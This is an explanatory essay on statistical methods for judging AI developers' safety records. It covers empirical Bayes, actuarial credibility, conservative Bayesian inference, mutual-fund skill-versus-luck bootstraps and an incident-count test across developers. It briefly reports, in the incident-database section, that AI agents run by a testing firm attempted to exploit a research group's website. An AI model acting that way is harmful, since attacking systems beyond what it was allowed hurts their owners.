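In the 1950s, the statistician Herbert Robbins found a way to do much the same calculation without assuming a gamma curve or any other shape. Suppose each person's count is Poisson, with a rate drawn from some unknown distribution. Let $f(x)$ be the share of people with a count of $x$. Then the expected rate of someone with a count of $x$ is

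$$E(\lambda\mid x)=\frac{(x+1)\,f(x+1)}{f(x)}.$$

The formula works because multiplying the Poisson probability of $x$ events by λ gives $x+1$ times the probability of $x+1$ events. Averaging these probabilities over all the people, with their different rates, gives the shares $f(x)$ and $f(x+1)$. An insurer can count both shares, so it doesn't need to know the distribution of rates.

One year's records from a European car insurer show how it works. Of 9,461 policyholders, 7,840 made no claim, 1,317 made one and 239 made two. The average was 0.214 claims each. For a driver with no claims, the formula gives

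$$\frac{1\times 1317}{7840}=0.168$$

expected claims in the following year, 22% below the average. For a driver with one claim, it gives 2 × 239/1,317, or 0.363. The clean year is worth a moderate discount, and the insurer needs no opinion about the individual driver to work it out.

The formula becomes erratic for claim counts that few drivers had. Four drivers had five claims and four had six, so it predicts six claims next year for a driver who had five, but only 1.75 for a driver who had six. Fitting a gamma curve to the same data gives steadier predictions of 1.34 and 1.57, and hardly changes the estimate for drivers with no claims, now 0.164.

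For AI developers, nearly all the data would be in the erratic part. If five developers have no serious incidents and a sixth has one, the formula gives each of the five a rate of 0.2 per period, based entirely on the sixth developer's incident. If all six have clean records, it gives them all a rate of zero. Estimating rates for a small industry therefore requires assumptions about the shape of the distribution, or evidence from outside its own incident counts.

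### How much weight a developer's own history deserves

Insurers face this problem whenever they price a policy for a client with a short history, and they handle it with a weighted average. The gamma-Poisson estimate has the same form:

$$\frac{a+k}{b+t}=Z\,\frac{k}{t}+(1-Z)\,\frac{a}{b},\qquad Z=\frac{t}{b+t}.$$

Here $k/t$ is the client's own rate, $a/b$ is the base rate, and $Z$ is the weight on the client's own history, which actuaries call its *credibility*. For a clean record the first term is zero, so $Z$ is also the fraction by which the estimate falls below the base rate. Four clean years have a credibility of 44% in the varied industry and 7% in the uniform one.

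The constant $b$ equals the average rate divided by the variance of the rates. When developers are more alike, $b$ is higher and credibility is lower. The gamma curve fitted to the car insurance data has a $b$ of about 3.3 years, so a driver's own history gets a weight of 23% after one year and 55% after four. Drivers evidently differ enough for a few years of claims to be informative. An insurer can tell this because it has thousands of customers. It would be a mistake to use the 3.3 years for AI developers, whose incidents are probably much rarer and may vary more or less than drivers' claims do.

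The $t$ in the formula should measure exposure, and calendar years may be a poor measure of it. Suppose one unit is a year's use of an average developer's models, and the varied industry's figures apply per unit. A developer with a tenth of the average use collects 0.4 units in four years, and its estimated rate is 0.5/5.4, or 0.093 per unit. One with ten times the average use collects 40 units, and its rate is 0.5/45, or 0.011 per unit. The larger developer's clean record is far more impressive, but because its models get ten units of use a year, it should still expect about 0.11 serious incidents a year, roughly 12 times as many as the smaller one. A regulator would use the rate per unit to judge a developer's practice and the rate per year to estimate total harm.

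### What the AI incident databases count

Applying any of this to AI requires a base rate for serious incidents. Several organisations collect AI incidents. The best-known collection is the AI Incident Database, a public archive of "harms or near harms" from deployed AI systems, whose incident numbers had reached 1828 by mid-November 2026. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which relies on this database, gives 233 reported incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025. The annual figure was below 100 before 2022.

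The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that uses software to collect incidents from news in many languages. It had listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards by November 2026. Stanford HAI reports that the monitor recorded 435 incidents in January 2026, more than the AI Incident Database had for all of 2025. The count can evidently differ more than tenfold depending on how incidents are collected and defined, so neither source's figure could serve as a base rate for serious incidents without a lot of sorting.

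A developer could appear in dozens of the database's entries and still have a clean record, because the incidents vary widely in severity. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists the 148 incidents added from May to July 2026. They range from a system that skipped or misread graduates' names at a college ceremony in Arizona to the reported role of an AI-enabled targeting system in a deadly American strike on an Iranian primary school. The largest groups are scams and impersonation, with 27 cases, and political influence operations, with 25. Eleven cases involve AI agents, cybersecurity or operational misuse, the group closest to a loss of control.

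When incidents are added also depends on the editors' work. Atherton counts 108 additions from November 2025 to January 2026, 37% more than in the quarter from May to July. But the later batch includes a scam dated January 2020 and a wrongful arrest from 2021. It also includes a large cluster from Kosovo, because Atherton noticed reports of manipulated media around an election there and searched back through local coverage. Atherton warns against using such clusters to measure how often harms occurred in a country or involved a company. Stanford HAI adds that the database leans towards English-language media and prominent cases, and that its totals for past years keep changing.

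The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* is the obvious source for comparing companies, because it sorts the database's reports by developer, cause and severity. An earlier version of its developer page covers incidents since 2015 that involved the ten most frequently reported developers. OpenAI accounted for 14% of these and Meta for 10%. OpenAI's count rose dramatically in 2023, after the launch of ChatGPT, as we would expect from the increase in use alone. Without exposure figures, we can't say which company had the higher incident rate. If OpenAI's systems had ten times as much relevant use as Meta's (an invented figure), OpenAI's rate would be about a seventh of Meta's, despite its 40% higher count.

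The developer is also unknown for almost half of the incidents. In late October 2026, for example, AI agents run by the testing firm Trajectory Labs attempted to exploit the website of Epoch AI, a research group. This is close to the kind of event that matters most for AI safety. The incident is in the AI Incident Database, but Epoch did not name a model or developer in its report because it had not verified which ones were involved. Until somebody does, the event cannot count against any developer's record. The MIT AI Risk Initiative uses a language model to classify the reports, of which there are now 1,600. It says that it has spot-checked the results but not yet completed a systematic validation, and it advises readers to treat the patterns as indicative.

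Annual incident totals don't account for growth in the use of AI, yet people often use them as evidence that safety is worsening. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) cites the rise from 149 incidents in 2023 to 362 in 2025 as a sign that assurance is falling behind deployment, and calls the figures severe underestimates. Many incidents may well go unreported. But the count rose by 55% from 2024 to 2025, and if use of AI doubled in that time (an invented figure), incidents per use fell by 22%. The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. That share is at least an attempt to adjust for growth in use, though the amount of news about AI is a poor measure of how much people use it.

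One survey of business leaders, by Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey, does have a proper count of organisations. In it, 8% of organisations reported AI incidents in 2025, the same share as in 2024. Half of those reported three to five. If all organisations had the same incident rate and incidents were independent, only about one in 900 of the affected organisations would have had three or more. So incidents were spread very unevenly across organisations, as accidents were among Greenwood and Yule's shell workers. We can't tell from the survey whether the worse records came from careless practice, heavier use of AI, or more diligent checking. The survey also covers mostly companies that use AI and uses a broad definition of harm, so the 8% can't serve as a base rate for catastrophes at frontier developers.

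One could instead count only severe events at the few frontier developers. Suppose five developers have each gone four years without one (invented figures again). If they all have the same rate, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/20, or 0.15 a year for each, compared with 0.75 from a single developer's record. But the credit each developer deserves depends on how much the five differ, and the pooled record doesn't show that, so anyone applying the gamma-Poisson model to frontier developers has to choose $b$ by judgement.

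### Starting from a single belief

Critics can fairly call a result arbitrary if it depends on somebody's judgement of $a$ and $b$. The same clean record can look impressive or worthless depending on the values chosen, so a developer and its rival could each choose values that suit them. Bishop and colleagues offer a partial answer, a method now known as *conservative Bayesian inference*. They observe that experts find it very hard to describe their beliefs as a complete distribution, so their method requires only one statement, such as "I am 99% confident that this system fails on at most one demand in 2,000". It then uses the most pessimistic distribution that agrees with the statement.

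Suppose an expert is 99% confident, before any testing, that the failure rate is at most one in 2,000. The most pessimistic distribution consistent with that belief puts 99% of the probability on a rate of exactly one in 2,000 and 1% on certain failure. The expected failure rate is then 0.0105, about 21 times one in 2,000, and nearly all of it comes from the 1% chance of certain failure. By the same reasoning, to claim an expected rate of one in 1,000, an expert would need to be 99.91% confident that the rate is at most one in 10,000.

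A clean run quickly lowers the expected failure rate. A system that has passed even one test is not certain to fail, so the 1% of doubt must be assigned to a lower failure rate. The worst case is a rate high enough to do damage but low enough that the system could plausibly have passed every test. After 50 clean demands, that rate is about 2%, and the expected failure rate falls from 0.0105 to 0.000573. Further clean tests bring the expected rate closer to 0.0005, or one in 2,000, but never below it.

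Bishop and colleagues left open whether the method extends to failures per unit of time. For an expected incident rate, the same reasoning works. Suppose an observer has confidence $1-x$ that a developer's rate is at most $y$. After $t$ clean years, the most pessimistic estimate is

$$h=\frac{(1-x)\,y\,e^{-yt}+x\,z\,e^{-zt}}{(1-x)\,e^{-yt}+x\,e^{-zt}},\qquad z=h+\frac{1}{t},$$

where $z$ is the worst rate to which the observer's doubt could attach.

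A hypothetical observer is 90% confident that a developer has at most 0.1 serious incidents a year. Before any record exists, the observer's estimate of the yearly rate has no upper limit, because the remaining 10% of the probability could be on an arbitrarily high rate. After one clean year, the upper limit is 0.14. It falls to 0.11 after four years and 0.104 after ten. Almost all the reduction comes early, because even a short clean record makes very high rates unlikely.

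The method also narrows some disagreements. After four clean years, an observer who began only 50% confident in the 0.1 figure would arrive at 0.17, and one who began 99% confident would arrive at 0.101, so their estimates would differ by less than a factor of two. The clean record does much less to resolve a dispute about the 0.1 figure itself. If a developer's staff are confident of 0.01 and its critics will accept only 0.1, no number of clean years will bring the critics' conservative estimate below 0.1.

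Bishop and colleagues consider this too conservative for a real expert, who would probably accept ever lower failure rates as the clean run grew. The lower limit disappears if the expert gives some probability, however small, to the system having no faults, and enough clean running can then bring the estimate as close to zero as one likes. An expert might reasonably allow for this possibility in a very simple program whose designers had formally verified parts of it. That is much harder to defend for a large language model, which nobody can check in that way and which people keep finding ways to misuse. The expert could instead state a second belief about very low failure rates, but Bishop and colleagues point out that people are notoriously bad at judging such extremes.

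The worst case also depends on the question. A distribution that gives a pessimistic expected rate may not give a pessimistic chance of ten more clean years, so that forecast would need its own calculation. The method also protects only against the parts of the prior that the expert left unstated. If the expert was wrong to be 90% confident, the result can still be too optimistic.

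## How mutual fund studies separate skill from luck

Economists have several decades of returns for thousands of funds, so they can estimate how much managers differ in skill rather than rely on judgement. Like Greenwood and Yule in their study of shell workers, they test whether more funds have done very well, and more have done very badly, than luck alone would produce. Fund returns are harder to analyse than accident counts because they depend on much besides the manager's choices and because many funds do well or badly in the same months.

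### From returns to alpha

When American shares rise, nearly every fund that holds them makes money, however poor its manager. Fama and French (2010), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, remove such effects with a regression, which finds the mix of common market movements that best matches a fund's own monthly returns:

$$R_{it}-R_{ft}=\alpha_i+b_i(R_{Mt}-R_{ft})+s_i\,\text{SMB}_t+h_i\,\text{HML}_t+e_{it}$$

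The left side is the return of fund $i$ in month $t$ minus the return on safe government bills. $R_{Mt}-R_{ft}$ is the stock market's return minus the return on the same bills. SMB is the return on small companies' shares minus the return on large companies' shares. HML is the return on shares that are cheap relative to the company's book value minus the return on expensive ones. The slopes $b$, $s$ and $h$ measure how strongly the fund moves with each factor, and $e$ is the unexplained remainder in each month. *Alpha*, written α, is the fund's average return beyond what its exposure to these factors explains. A four-factor version adds momentum, the return on recent winners minus the return on recent losers. Momentum averaged 0.79% a month from 1984 to 2006, so without that factor a manager who just bought recent winners could appear skilled.

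Suppose a fund earned 14 percentage points a year more than government bills (invented figures). The market earned 10 points more than bills, and the fund's market slope is 1.1, which accounts for 11 points. Small companies beat large ones by 5 points, and the fund's slope on that factor is 0.4, which accounts for another 2. The remaining point is the fund's alpha. An investor could have earned the other 13 points from a mix of passive investments.

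Alpha corresponds to safety skill because it is the part of a fund's return that remains after adjusting for conditions that would have affected anyone in the same position. But it depends on which factors the regression includes. If the regression omits something that raised many funds' returns, the gain is counted as their managers' skill. A manager who risks a rare but ruinous loss can also have a positive alpha until that loss occurs.

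An alpha of 6% a year also means little for a fund that is two years old or makes very risky bets, since luck could easily produce it. Researchers therefore calculate a *t-statistic* by dividing each alpha by its standard error, which measures how far the estimate would typically stray from the true value by chance. The standard error is larger when a fund's unexplained returns are more volatile, and it shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of months of data. If two funds each have an alpha of 6%, with standard errors of 2% and 6%, their t-statistics are 3 and 1, and only the first fund's alpha is hard to attribute to luck.

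### Simulating funds without skill

Even a t-statistic of 3 is weak evidence of skill if the fund was picked for having the best record. Among 1,000 unskilled funds with independent, normally distributed returns, there is a 74% chance that at least one will have a t-statistic above 3.

Real funds are messier than this. Kosowski, Timmermann and colleagues (2005), in *Can Mutual Fund "Stars" Really Pick Stocks?*, a paper that the Journal of Finance published in 2006, rejected the normal distribution for the alphas of 48% of funds. The departures were often largest for funds with extreme alphas, which are the ones people want to judge. Both they and Fama and French therefore use a *bootstrap*, a method that simulates many artificial datasets, here by resampling the real one, to show what luck alone would produce. It works as follows:

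1. Run the regression for every real fund, and record its alpha and t-statistic.
2. Subtract each fund's estimated alpha from its monthly returns. The returns fluctuate as much as before, but the fund's true alpha in this artificial world is exactly zero.
3. Draw months at random from the record, allowing repeats, to make an artificial history. Some months will appear several times and others not at all.
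4. Run the regression again on the artificial history. Most funds will now have an estimated alpha above or below zero, because they happened to draw more good months or more bad ones.
5. Rank the simulated funds by t-statistic, and note the values at chosen points, such as the 95th percentile (the value that 95% of funds fall below).
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 thousands of times, and compare the real ranking with the simulated ones.

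Researchers compare the real funds with each simulated run at the same rank, matching the best real fund against the best simulated fund and the real 95th percentile against the simulated one. If only 1% of the runs have a 95th percentile as high as the real one, luck is a poor explanation for how well the top funds did.

Cochrane, in *Fama and French Mutual Funds notes*, uses an extreme example to explain why this works. One manager always earns 5% and another always loses 5%. Once we subtract their averages, nothing is left to resample, so every simulated alpha is zero. Luck cannot account for any of the gap between the two managers, because their returns never vary. In general, the variation in a fund's returns over time limits how far luck could have moved its average. If true alphas have a variance of $\sigma_\alpha^2$ across funds, and each fund has $T$ months of unexplained returns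 with variance $\sigma_e^2$, then

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\alpha)=\sigma_\alpha^2+\frac{\sigma_e^2}{T}.$$

The simulation gives the last term, and subtracting it from the variance of the real estimates leaves the variance of true skill. The same subtraction gave the spread in the shell workers' accident rates. Cochrane applies it to t-statistics from Fama and French's work. The t-statistics had a standard deviation of 1.32 across real funds and 1.18 in the simulations, which leaves 0.60 for differences in skill ($1.18^2+0.60^2\approx1.32^2$). The calculation shows that some funds have skill, but not which ones.

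### Drawing months for one fund or for all

Kosowski and colleagues draw a separate set of months for each fund. *New Evidence on Mutual Fund Performance* (Blake, Caulfield and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a simulated history in which the first draw might be month 37 of the record for one fund and month 92 for another. Kosowski and colleagues resample only the unexplained part of each return and leave the market factors in their historical order. Fama and French draw whole months for all funds together. If month 37 comes up, every fund that existed then gets its return from that month, along with that month's factors.

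Whether the simulation draws the same months for all funds or draws months separately for each fund matters when funds share shocks that the factors don't capture. Suppose many funds own the same technology shares, which collapse in month 37. If the simulation draws the same months for all funds, the collapse hits these funds together, several times in some runs and never in others, so the simulated rankings vary a lot from run to run. If it draws months separately for each fund, one fund's bad month coincides with another's good month, and the shocks largely cancel out across funds. The rankings then vary too little, and a real ranking that is only slightly unusual looks too unusual to be luck.

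Kosowski and colleagues studied 1,788 American funds with at least five years of returns between 1975 and 2002. After costs, 29 funds had an alpha above 10% a year, whereas simulations of luck alone produced nine on average. They estimated that about half the managers with alphas above 7% were skilled and half were lucky. When they ranked funds by t-statistic, roughly the top 5% did better than luck could explain after costs. Before costs, using a measure based on the shares that funds held, roughly the top 20% did. Another 128 funds had an alpha below −6%, about twice the 63 expected from luck. The evidence of skill was weaker after 1990, when the number of funds was much larger.

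Fama and French's results were much less encouraging. They ran 10,000 simulations using the returns of 3,156 American funds from January 1984 to September 2006. The table gives their t-statistics from the three-factor regression. "Before costs" means before deducting the fees and other expenses in a fund's published expense ratio, but after deducting trading costs.

| Percentile of funds | Average in simulations with zero alpha | Real funds after costs | Real funds before costs |
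|---|---|---|---|
| 5th | −1.71 | −2.84 | −2.19 |
| 10th | −1.32 | −2.34 | −1.72 |
| 50th | −0.01 | −0.62 | −0.06 |
| 90th | 1.30 | 1.01 | 1.59 |
| 95th | 1.68 | 1.54 | 2.04 |
| 99th | 2.45 | 2.47 | 3.03 |

A manager whose alpha is zero after costs has just enough skill to cover what the fund charges and spends. Real funds did worse than the simulated zero-alpha funds at nearly every rank, so most managers did not have that much skill. Funds around the 90th percentile beat their benchmarks by more than 3.3% a year while they were in the sample, but the 90th percentile was even higher in about 92% of the simulated runs. Fama and French conclude that most of these managers, whom many investors would have thought brilliant, had been lucky and did not have enough skill to cover their costs.

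Before costs, the real funds were more spread out than the simulated ones at both ends, which suggests that some managers have skill and others hurt returns. No single rank gives overwhelming evidence. At the 95th percentile, for example, 8% of the simulated runs did at least as well as the real funds. Fama and French estimate from the overall spread that true alphas before costs have a standard deviation of about 1.25% a year. If true alphas are normally distributed around zero, about one fund in six has a true alpha above 1.25%, and about one in 40 above 2.5%.

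These differences are small next to the uncertainty about any one fund. The average standard error of a fund's alpha was 3.4% a year, even though the average fund had more than nine years of returns. We can use these figures to calculate the weight that a fund's own record deserves, as an insurer would:

$$Z=\frac{1.25^2}{1.25^2+3.4^2}\approx 12\%.$$

That is about half the 23% that applied to a single year of claims in the car insurance example. If a typical fund has a measured alpha of 5% before costs, our best estimate of its true alpha is about 0.6%.

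### How much the method changes the verdict

Both American studies measured performance after costs, but they used different periods, rules for including funds, and simulations. To separate the effects of these differences, Fama and French ran their own simulations on the earlier period. The table shows the share of simulated runs in which the 95th percentile fell below the actual 95th percentile, using the four-factor regression after costs. A figure near 100% is evidence of skill.

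| How the simulation draws months | Funds included | Period | Runs below the real 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separately for each fund | At least 60 months of returns | 1975–2002 | Over 99% |
| Together for all funds | At least 60 months of returns | 1975–2002 | 82% |
| Together for all funds | At least 8 months after reaching $5 million | 1975–2002 | 68% |
| Together for all funds | At least 8 months after reaching $5 million | 1984–2006 | 24% |

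Drawing whole months is enough to weaken the evidence of skill from overwhelming to a result that luck would match in nearly one simulation run in five. Requiring 60 months of returns also makes the industry look better than it is, because funds that do badly tend to close early. Changing the period studied weakens the evidence most. Fama and French suggest that skilled managers may have lost their edge or left for hedge funds, or that an influx of mediocre managers may have made them harder to detect. They add that the older data may be less reliable.

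Kosowski and colleagues had checked whether shared shocks affected their results. The unexplained returns of different funds had an average correlation of only 0.09, and the results hardly changed when they drew those returns from the same months for all funds. Fama and French reply that this check did not draw the market factors together with the funds' returns, so it missed any tendency for the factors and the unexplained returns to become volatile at the same time.

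Blake and colleagues applied both methods to the same 552 British funds, each with at least eight months of returns between January 1998 and September 2008. Before management fees, the 99th percentile of the funds' actual t-statistics was 3.08. When they drew months separately for each fund, 90% of the simulated values lay between 1.77 and 3.06, so the top 1% of funds were just above the range expected from luck. When they drew whole months, the range was 1.43 to 3.36, so luck could explain the same result. The two methods gave similar averages and disagreed almost entirely because the simulated values varied more with whole months. After fees, neither method showed any significant outperformance.

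### False alarms and missed skill

Nobody knows which real funds have skill, so it is hard to tell which method detects it better. Harvey and Liu (2022), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, got around this by planting skill in the data. In their main test, they took 186 funds with complete returns from 1984 to 1988 and set every alpha to zero. They then gave a random 5% of the funds a positive alpha proportional to the volatility of each fund's unexplained returns. They resampled the months to create new histories, deleted some returns to imitate short-lived funds, and measured how often each method detected the planted skill. They also ran the test without planted skill to count false positives.

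The method of Kosowski and colleagues produced too many false positives. When there is no skill, a test at the 5% level should give a positive result 5% of the time, but this one did so between 8.5% and 23.2% of the time, depending on the rank that Harvey and Liu examined. A positive result from a true 5% test can favour skill over luck by up to 20 to one, whereas with a false positive rate of 23.2% the maximum is about 4.3 to one. Drawing the unexplained returns from the same months for all funds usually reduced the false positives, but there were still too many unless the simulation also drew the market factors from those months.

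Fama and French's method had the opposite fault. Even at the 10% significance level, its power never exceeded 15%, so it missed the planted skill at least 85% of the time. That skill was substantial, with the best of the skilled funds averaging an alpha of about 13% a year.

Harvey and Liu trace part of the problem to funds with short histories. When a simulation draws whole months from the entire period, a fund with 23 months of real returns may end up with as few as 11 or as many as about 42. With only 11 months, the regression can easily produce a very large t-statistic by chance. Missing months make extreme t-statistics much more common, while extra months change the distribution very little, so the two don't offset each other as Fama and French had expected. The simulated funds therefore look luckier than real unskilled funds would, which inflates the standard that real funds have to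 beat.

Harvey and Liu recommend still drawing whole months but including only funds with at least 60 months of returns. Another option is to keep the shorter histories and discard implausible t-statistics from each simulated run, which meant dropping about 15 of the 2,876 funds in their full sample. Either change brings the false positive rate close to what it should be. But in the main test, the 60-month rule raised the highest power only to 22.4%. Power stayed low because unskilled funds outnumber skilled ones by 19 to one, so the luckiest unskilled funds do about as well as the best skilled ones. On average, the highest alpha in the unskilled group was above the best skilled fund's 11%. Even when Harvey and Liu made one fund in ten skilled and gave those funds larger alphas, the highest power was 66%.

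A study that fails to reject luck may therefore provide almost no evidence about whether skill exists. With 15% power, a test fails to reject luck 85% of the time even when skill of the planted kind is present, so that result favours "no skill" by at most 1.18 to one. Similarly, if the invented developer Alder fails the ten-year test, the result favours "average" over "twice as safe" by only about 1.2 to one.

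Fama and French are right that their simulations have the power to estimate how much skill varies across funds. With over 3,000 funds, they could narrow the standard deviation of true alphas before costs to between 0.75% and 1.75% a year, if they accepted a 20% chance of error at each end. That calculation assumes that skill varies smoothly across all funds. Harvey and Liu instead looked for a small skilled minority among funds that otherwise have no skill, which is much harder to detect. After correcting the method, they find evidence for outperformance that falls between the results of the two earlier studies.

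### Do past winners keep winning?

If good results come from skill, funds that do well should tend to do well again. *U.S. Persistence Scorecard* (Ganti, Di Gioia and colleagues) tracks this every year for S&P Dow Jones Indices, which has a commercial interest in passive investing. Of the 505 American share funds in the top quarter by return in 2021, none stayed there every year to 2025. But if each year's ranking were pure luck, only about two funds would be expected to do so, and there would be a 14% chance that none did.

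About 177 of the 505 funds were in the top quarter again in 2022, but only two of those stayed there in 2023. About 44 would have stayed if their results had been independent luck. It's hardly plausible that so many managers were separately unlucky in the same year. They probably held similar kinds of shares, which did relatively well in 2022 and badly in 2023. By contrast, 33% of the funds in the top quarter in 2023 stayed there for the next two years, compared with the 6% expected by chance. The scorecard ranks funds by raw returns rather than alpha, so a change in which shares are doing well can move hundreds of funds up or down together.

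Ganti and colleagues nevertheless see evidence of luck in the results for funds that invest in large companies. Of those in the top half in 2021, 4.5% stayed there through 2025, compared with 6.25% expected by chance. This is a good reason not to choose a fund by its recent ranking, but weak evidence about skill, because the ranking doesn't adjust for market factors. The methods behind a related S&P scorecard, which compares funds with S&P's indices, are also disputed. The Investment Adviser Association's *Active Management Performs Much Better Than SPIVA U.S. Scorecard States* (2026) describes a study, supported by the association's own council of active managers, which argues that the scorecard substantially understates how well actively managed funds perform.

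Ranking funds by alpha gives a more favourable result. Kosowski and colleagues sorted funds by their alphas over three years and followed them for the next year. The top tenth earned an alpha of about 1% a year after costs, which was significant in their bootstrap but not in a standard test. Their method tends to find skill too easily, which may have affected this result as well. Fama and French have a different objection to persistence tests. They argue that a few years of returns are so noisy that most past winners will be lucky funds, so there may be little persistence even if some managers are skilled.

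Skill may also persist without showing up in percentage returns. *Measuring Skill in the Mutual Fund Industry* (2015) measures skill by the value a fund extracts from the markets, which averaged about $3.2 million a year, and finds large differences between funds that persisted for as long as ten years. If investors notice a good manager, they will put more money into the fund, and large sums are often harder to invest well than small ones. The fund's alpha may then fall even if the manager is as skilled as before. An alpha of 1% on $1 billion is worth as much as an alpha of 10% on $100 million, so the manager with the lower alpha is not necessarily less skilled.

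## Applying the bootstrap to incident counts across developers

We test AI developers the way economists test funds, but use counts of serious incidents instead of returns. We check whether the incidents are more concentrated in a few companies than they would be by chance if every company had the same incident rate.

### What replaces alpha

| Fund test | Incident test |
|---|---|
| A fund's returns | A developer's count of serious incidents |
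| Market factors | Exposure and model capability |
| Alpha | Expected incidents minus actual incidents |
| Null hypothesis: every fund has a true alpha of zero | Null hypothesis: every developer has the same incident rate, after adjusting for capability |
| Draw months at random | Assign incidents to developers at random |

If all developers are equally safe, developer $i$ should expect

$$m_i=\lambda_0\,E_i\,c_i$$

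incidents, where $\lambda_0$ is the common rate, $E_i$ is the developer's exposure, and $c_i$ is how much more dangerous a unit of use is with its models than with some reference model. Suppose the common rate is 0.1 incidents per unit, and a developer has 10 units of exposure and models that are 1.5 times as dangerous as the reference (all invented figures). It should expect 1.5 incidents. If it had one, the gap is 0.5, and if it had none, the gap is 1.5.

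The gap between a developer's expected and actual incident counts is a mixture of skill and luck, like a fund's estimated alpha. But unlike alpha, the gap can't exceed the expected count, because no developer can have fewer than zero incidents. A developer expected to have 0.1 incidents can do at most 0.1 better than expected, however careful it is.

The capability factor $c_i$ is hard to estimate because there are too few incidents to measure how much more dangerous a stronger model is. A fund's regression, by comparison, can use years of monthly returns to estimate the effect of each market factor. The estimate of $c_i$ would have to come from other evidence, such as tests of how often models complete harmful tasks, and analysts could reasonably disagree about it. A developer also gets no credit under this adjustment for holding back a dangerous model, because doing so lowers both the expected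 and actual counts. That is appropriate for judging safety skill at a given capability, but not for judging total harm.

Exposure is easier to measure in principle. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) proposes a different "exposure proxy" for each type of AI system, to turn raw counts into rates. It also estimates how long incidents take to reach the databases, and corrects recent counts for incidents not yet recorded. Without that correction, recent counts are too low, which most favours developers whose systems have grown fastest in use, because more of their exposure is recent.

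The test must account for exposure to be useful on real data. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) matched 1,901 AI incidents to the companies that provided or deployed the systems. Five of the 145 companies (Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft) accounted for 76% of the incidents. With equal exposure and equal rates, five companies should have had about 3%. But these five are very large and get more press coverage. A test that assumed equal exposure would strongly reject luck, but the result would only reflect differences in company size.

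### Why resampling zeros does not work

Suppose a developer has had 48 months without an incident, and we resample those months as in the fund bootstrap. Every artificial history will also have no incidents, which would suggest that luck played no part in the record. That conclusion made sense for the manager who always earns 5%, but a developer with no incidents may simply have a low incident rate and so little exposure that 48 months were too few to reveal the variation.

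We therefore have to borrow information from the other developers. With eight developers and 48 months each, there are 384 developer-months. We could pool them and draw 48 for each developer. If six of the 384 contain an incident, each developer would have a 47% chance of a clean record, almost exactly what $e^{-m}$ gives for an expected count of 0.75. Pooling the months assumes that all developers have the same rate, which is the null hypothesis we want to test.

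It is simpler to keep the total number of incidents fixed and reassign them at random. If counts are Poisson and developers share a common rate, each incident has a probability of

$$p_i=\frac{E_i c_i}{\sum_j E_j c_j}$$

of belonging to developer $i$. The common rate $\lambda_0$ has cancelled out, so we don't need to know how dangerous the industry is overall. The test goes as follows:

1. Choose the severity threshold, the period and the list of developers before looking at the counts.
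2. Estimate each developer's exposure and capability factor, and calculate its share $p_i$.
3. Count the serious incidents in the whole industry, and call the total $N$.
4. Assign each of the $N$ incidents to a developer at random, using the shares as probabilities.
5. Count how many developers have a clean record in this artificial industry.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 many times, say 10,000.
7. Find the proportion of artificial industries with at least as many clean records as the real one. This is the p-value.

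Step 3 requires a rule for incidents that involve more than one company. Allmendinger and colleagues assign an incident to whoever deployed the system, or to the provider if they can't identify a deployer, and split it equally if there are several. Splitting works for percentages, but the simulation needs whole incidents, so an analyst would have to assign each shared incident to one company or treat it as a joint event.

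Allmendinger and colleagues used a similar simulation to study whether companies had warned investors about a type of risk before an incident of that type occurred. Companies had done so for 62% of system failures, but for only 1% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. To see whether chance could explain the difference, the researchers shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents within each year, 1,000 times. The shuffled data gave rates of 54% and 29%, so chance is a poor explanation for the 1%. However, they had 1,901 incidents to shuffle, and a test of serious incidents at frontier developers would have very few.

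### Eight developers and six incidents

In a hypothetical industry, eight developers with equal exposure and equally capable models have had six serious incidents between them. This case is small enough to calculate exactly, without simulation.

If all eight have the same rate, each incident is equally likely to be at any of them. A particular developer avoids one incident with probability 7/8 and all six with probability $(7/8)^6$, or 45%. The expected number of clean records is therefore

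$$8\times\left(\tfrac{7}{8}\right)^6\approx 3.6.$$

So nearly half the industry would have a clean record even if nobody were any safer than anybody else.

To find how often there are more, we count the ways of assigning six incidents to eight developers, of which there are $8^6$, or 262,144. For exactly six clean records, the incidents must all be at two developers, with at least one each. There are 28 ways to choose the two and $2^6-2=62$ ways to divide the incidents between them, which makes 1,736. All six incidents can be at one developer in eight ways. The chance of six or more clean records is

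$$\frac{1{,}736+8}{262{,}144}\approx 0.7\%.$$

For exactly five clean records, there are 56 ways to choose the three developers with incidents and $3^6-3\times 2^6+3=540$ ways to divide the incidents so that each of the three has at least one. This gives $56\times 540=30,240$ ways. Adding the cases with more than five clean records brings the chance of five or more to 12%.

A test at the 5% level can therefore reject luck only if at least six of the eight developers have clean records. Now suppose that four of the developers really are ten times safer than the other four. Each incident then has a 10/44 chance of being at any particular careless developer and a 1/44 chance of being at any particular careful one. Six or more clean records nearly always means that two careless developers had all the incidents, which has a probability of

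$$6\times\left[\left(\tfrac{20}{44}\right)^6-2\left(\tfrac{10}{44}\right)^6\right]\approx 5.1\%.$$

The other possibilities bring the total to 5.4%. The test has about 5% power, so it would miss a tenfold difference in safety 19 times out of 20.

| Clean records among eight developers | Chance if all are equally safe | Chance if four are ten times safer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.7% | 0.8% |
| 3 | 38.5% | 12.2% |
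| 4 | 41.7% | 45.1% |
| 5 | 11.5% | 36.6% |
| 6 or more | 0.7% | 5.4% |

Four clean records are almost equally likely whether half the developers are ten times safer than the other half or all are equally safe, with a likelihood ratio of only 1.08. Five clean records are about three times as likely under the tenfold difference, even though the test would not reject luck. Two clean records are about ten times as likely under equal safety.

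The difference, if it existed, would still matter a lot to anyone choosing between the developers. A careful developer would have an 87% chance of a clean record and a careless one 21%, so about 80% of clean records would belong to careful developers.

Counting only clean records ignores how the incidents are distributed among the other developers. We could instead reject luck as the explanation when one developer has at least four of the six incidents, or when two have three each. That happens 2.6% of the time if the developers are equally safe and 12% of the time with the tenfold difference, so power more than doubles but remains poor. A test of this kind would need roughly 20 serious incidents across the industry to reach 80% power.

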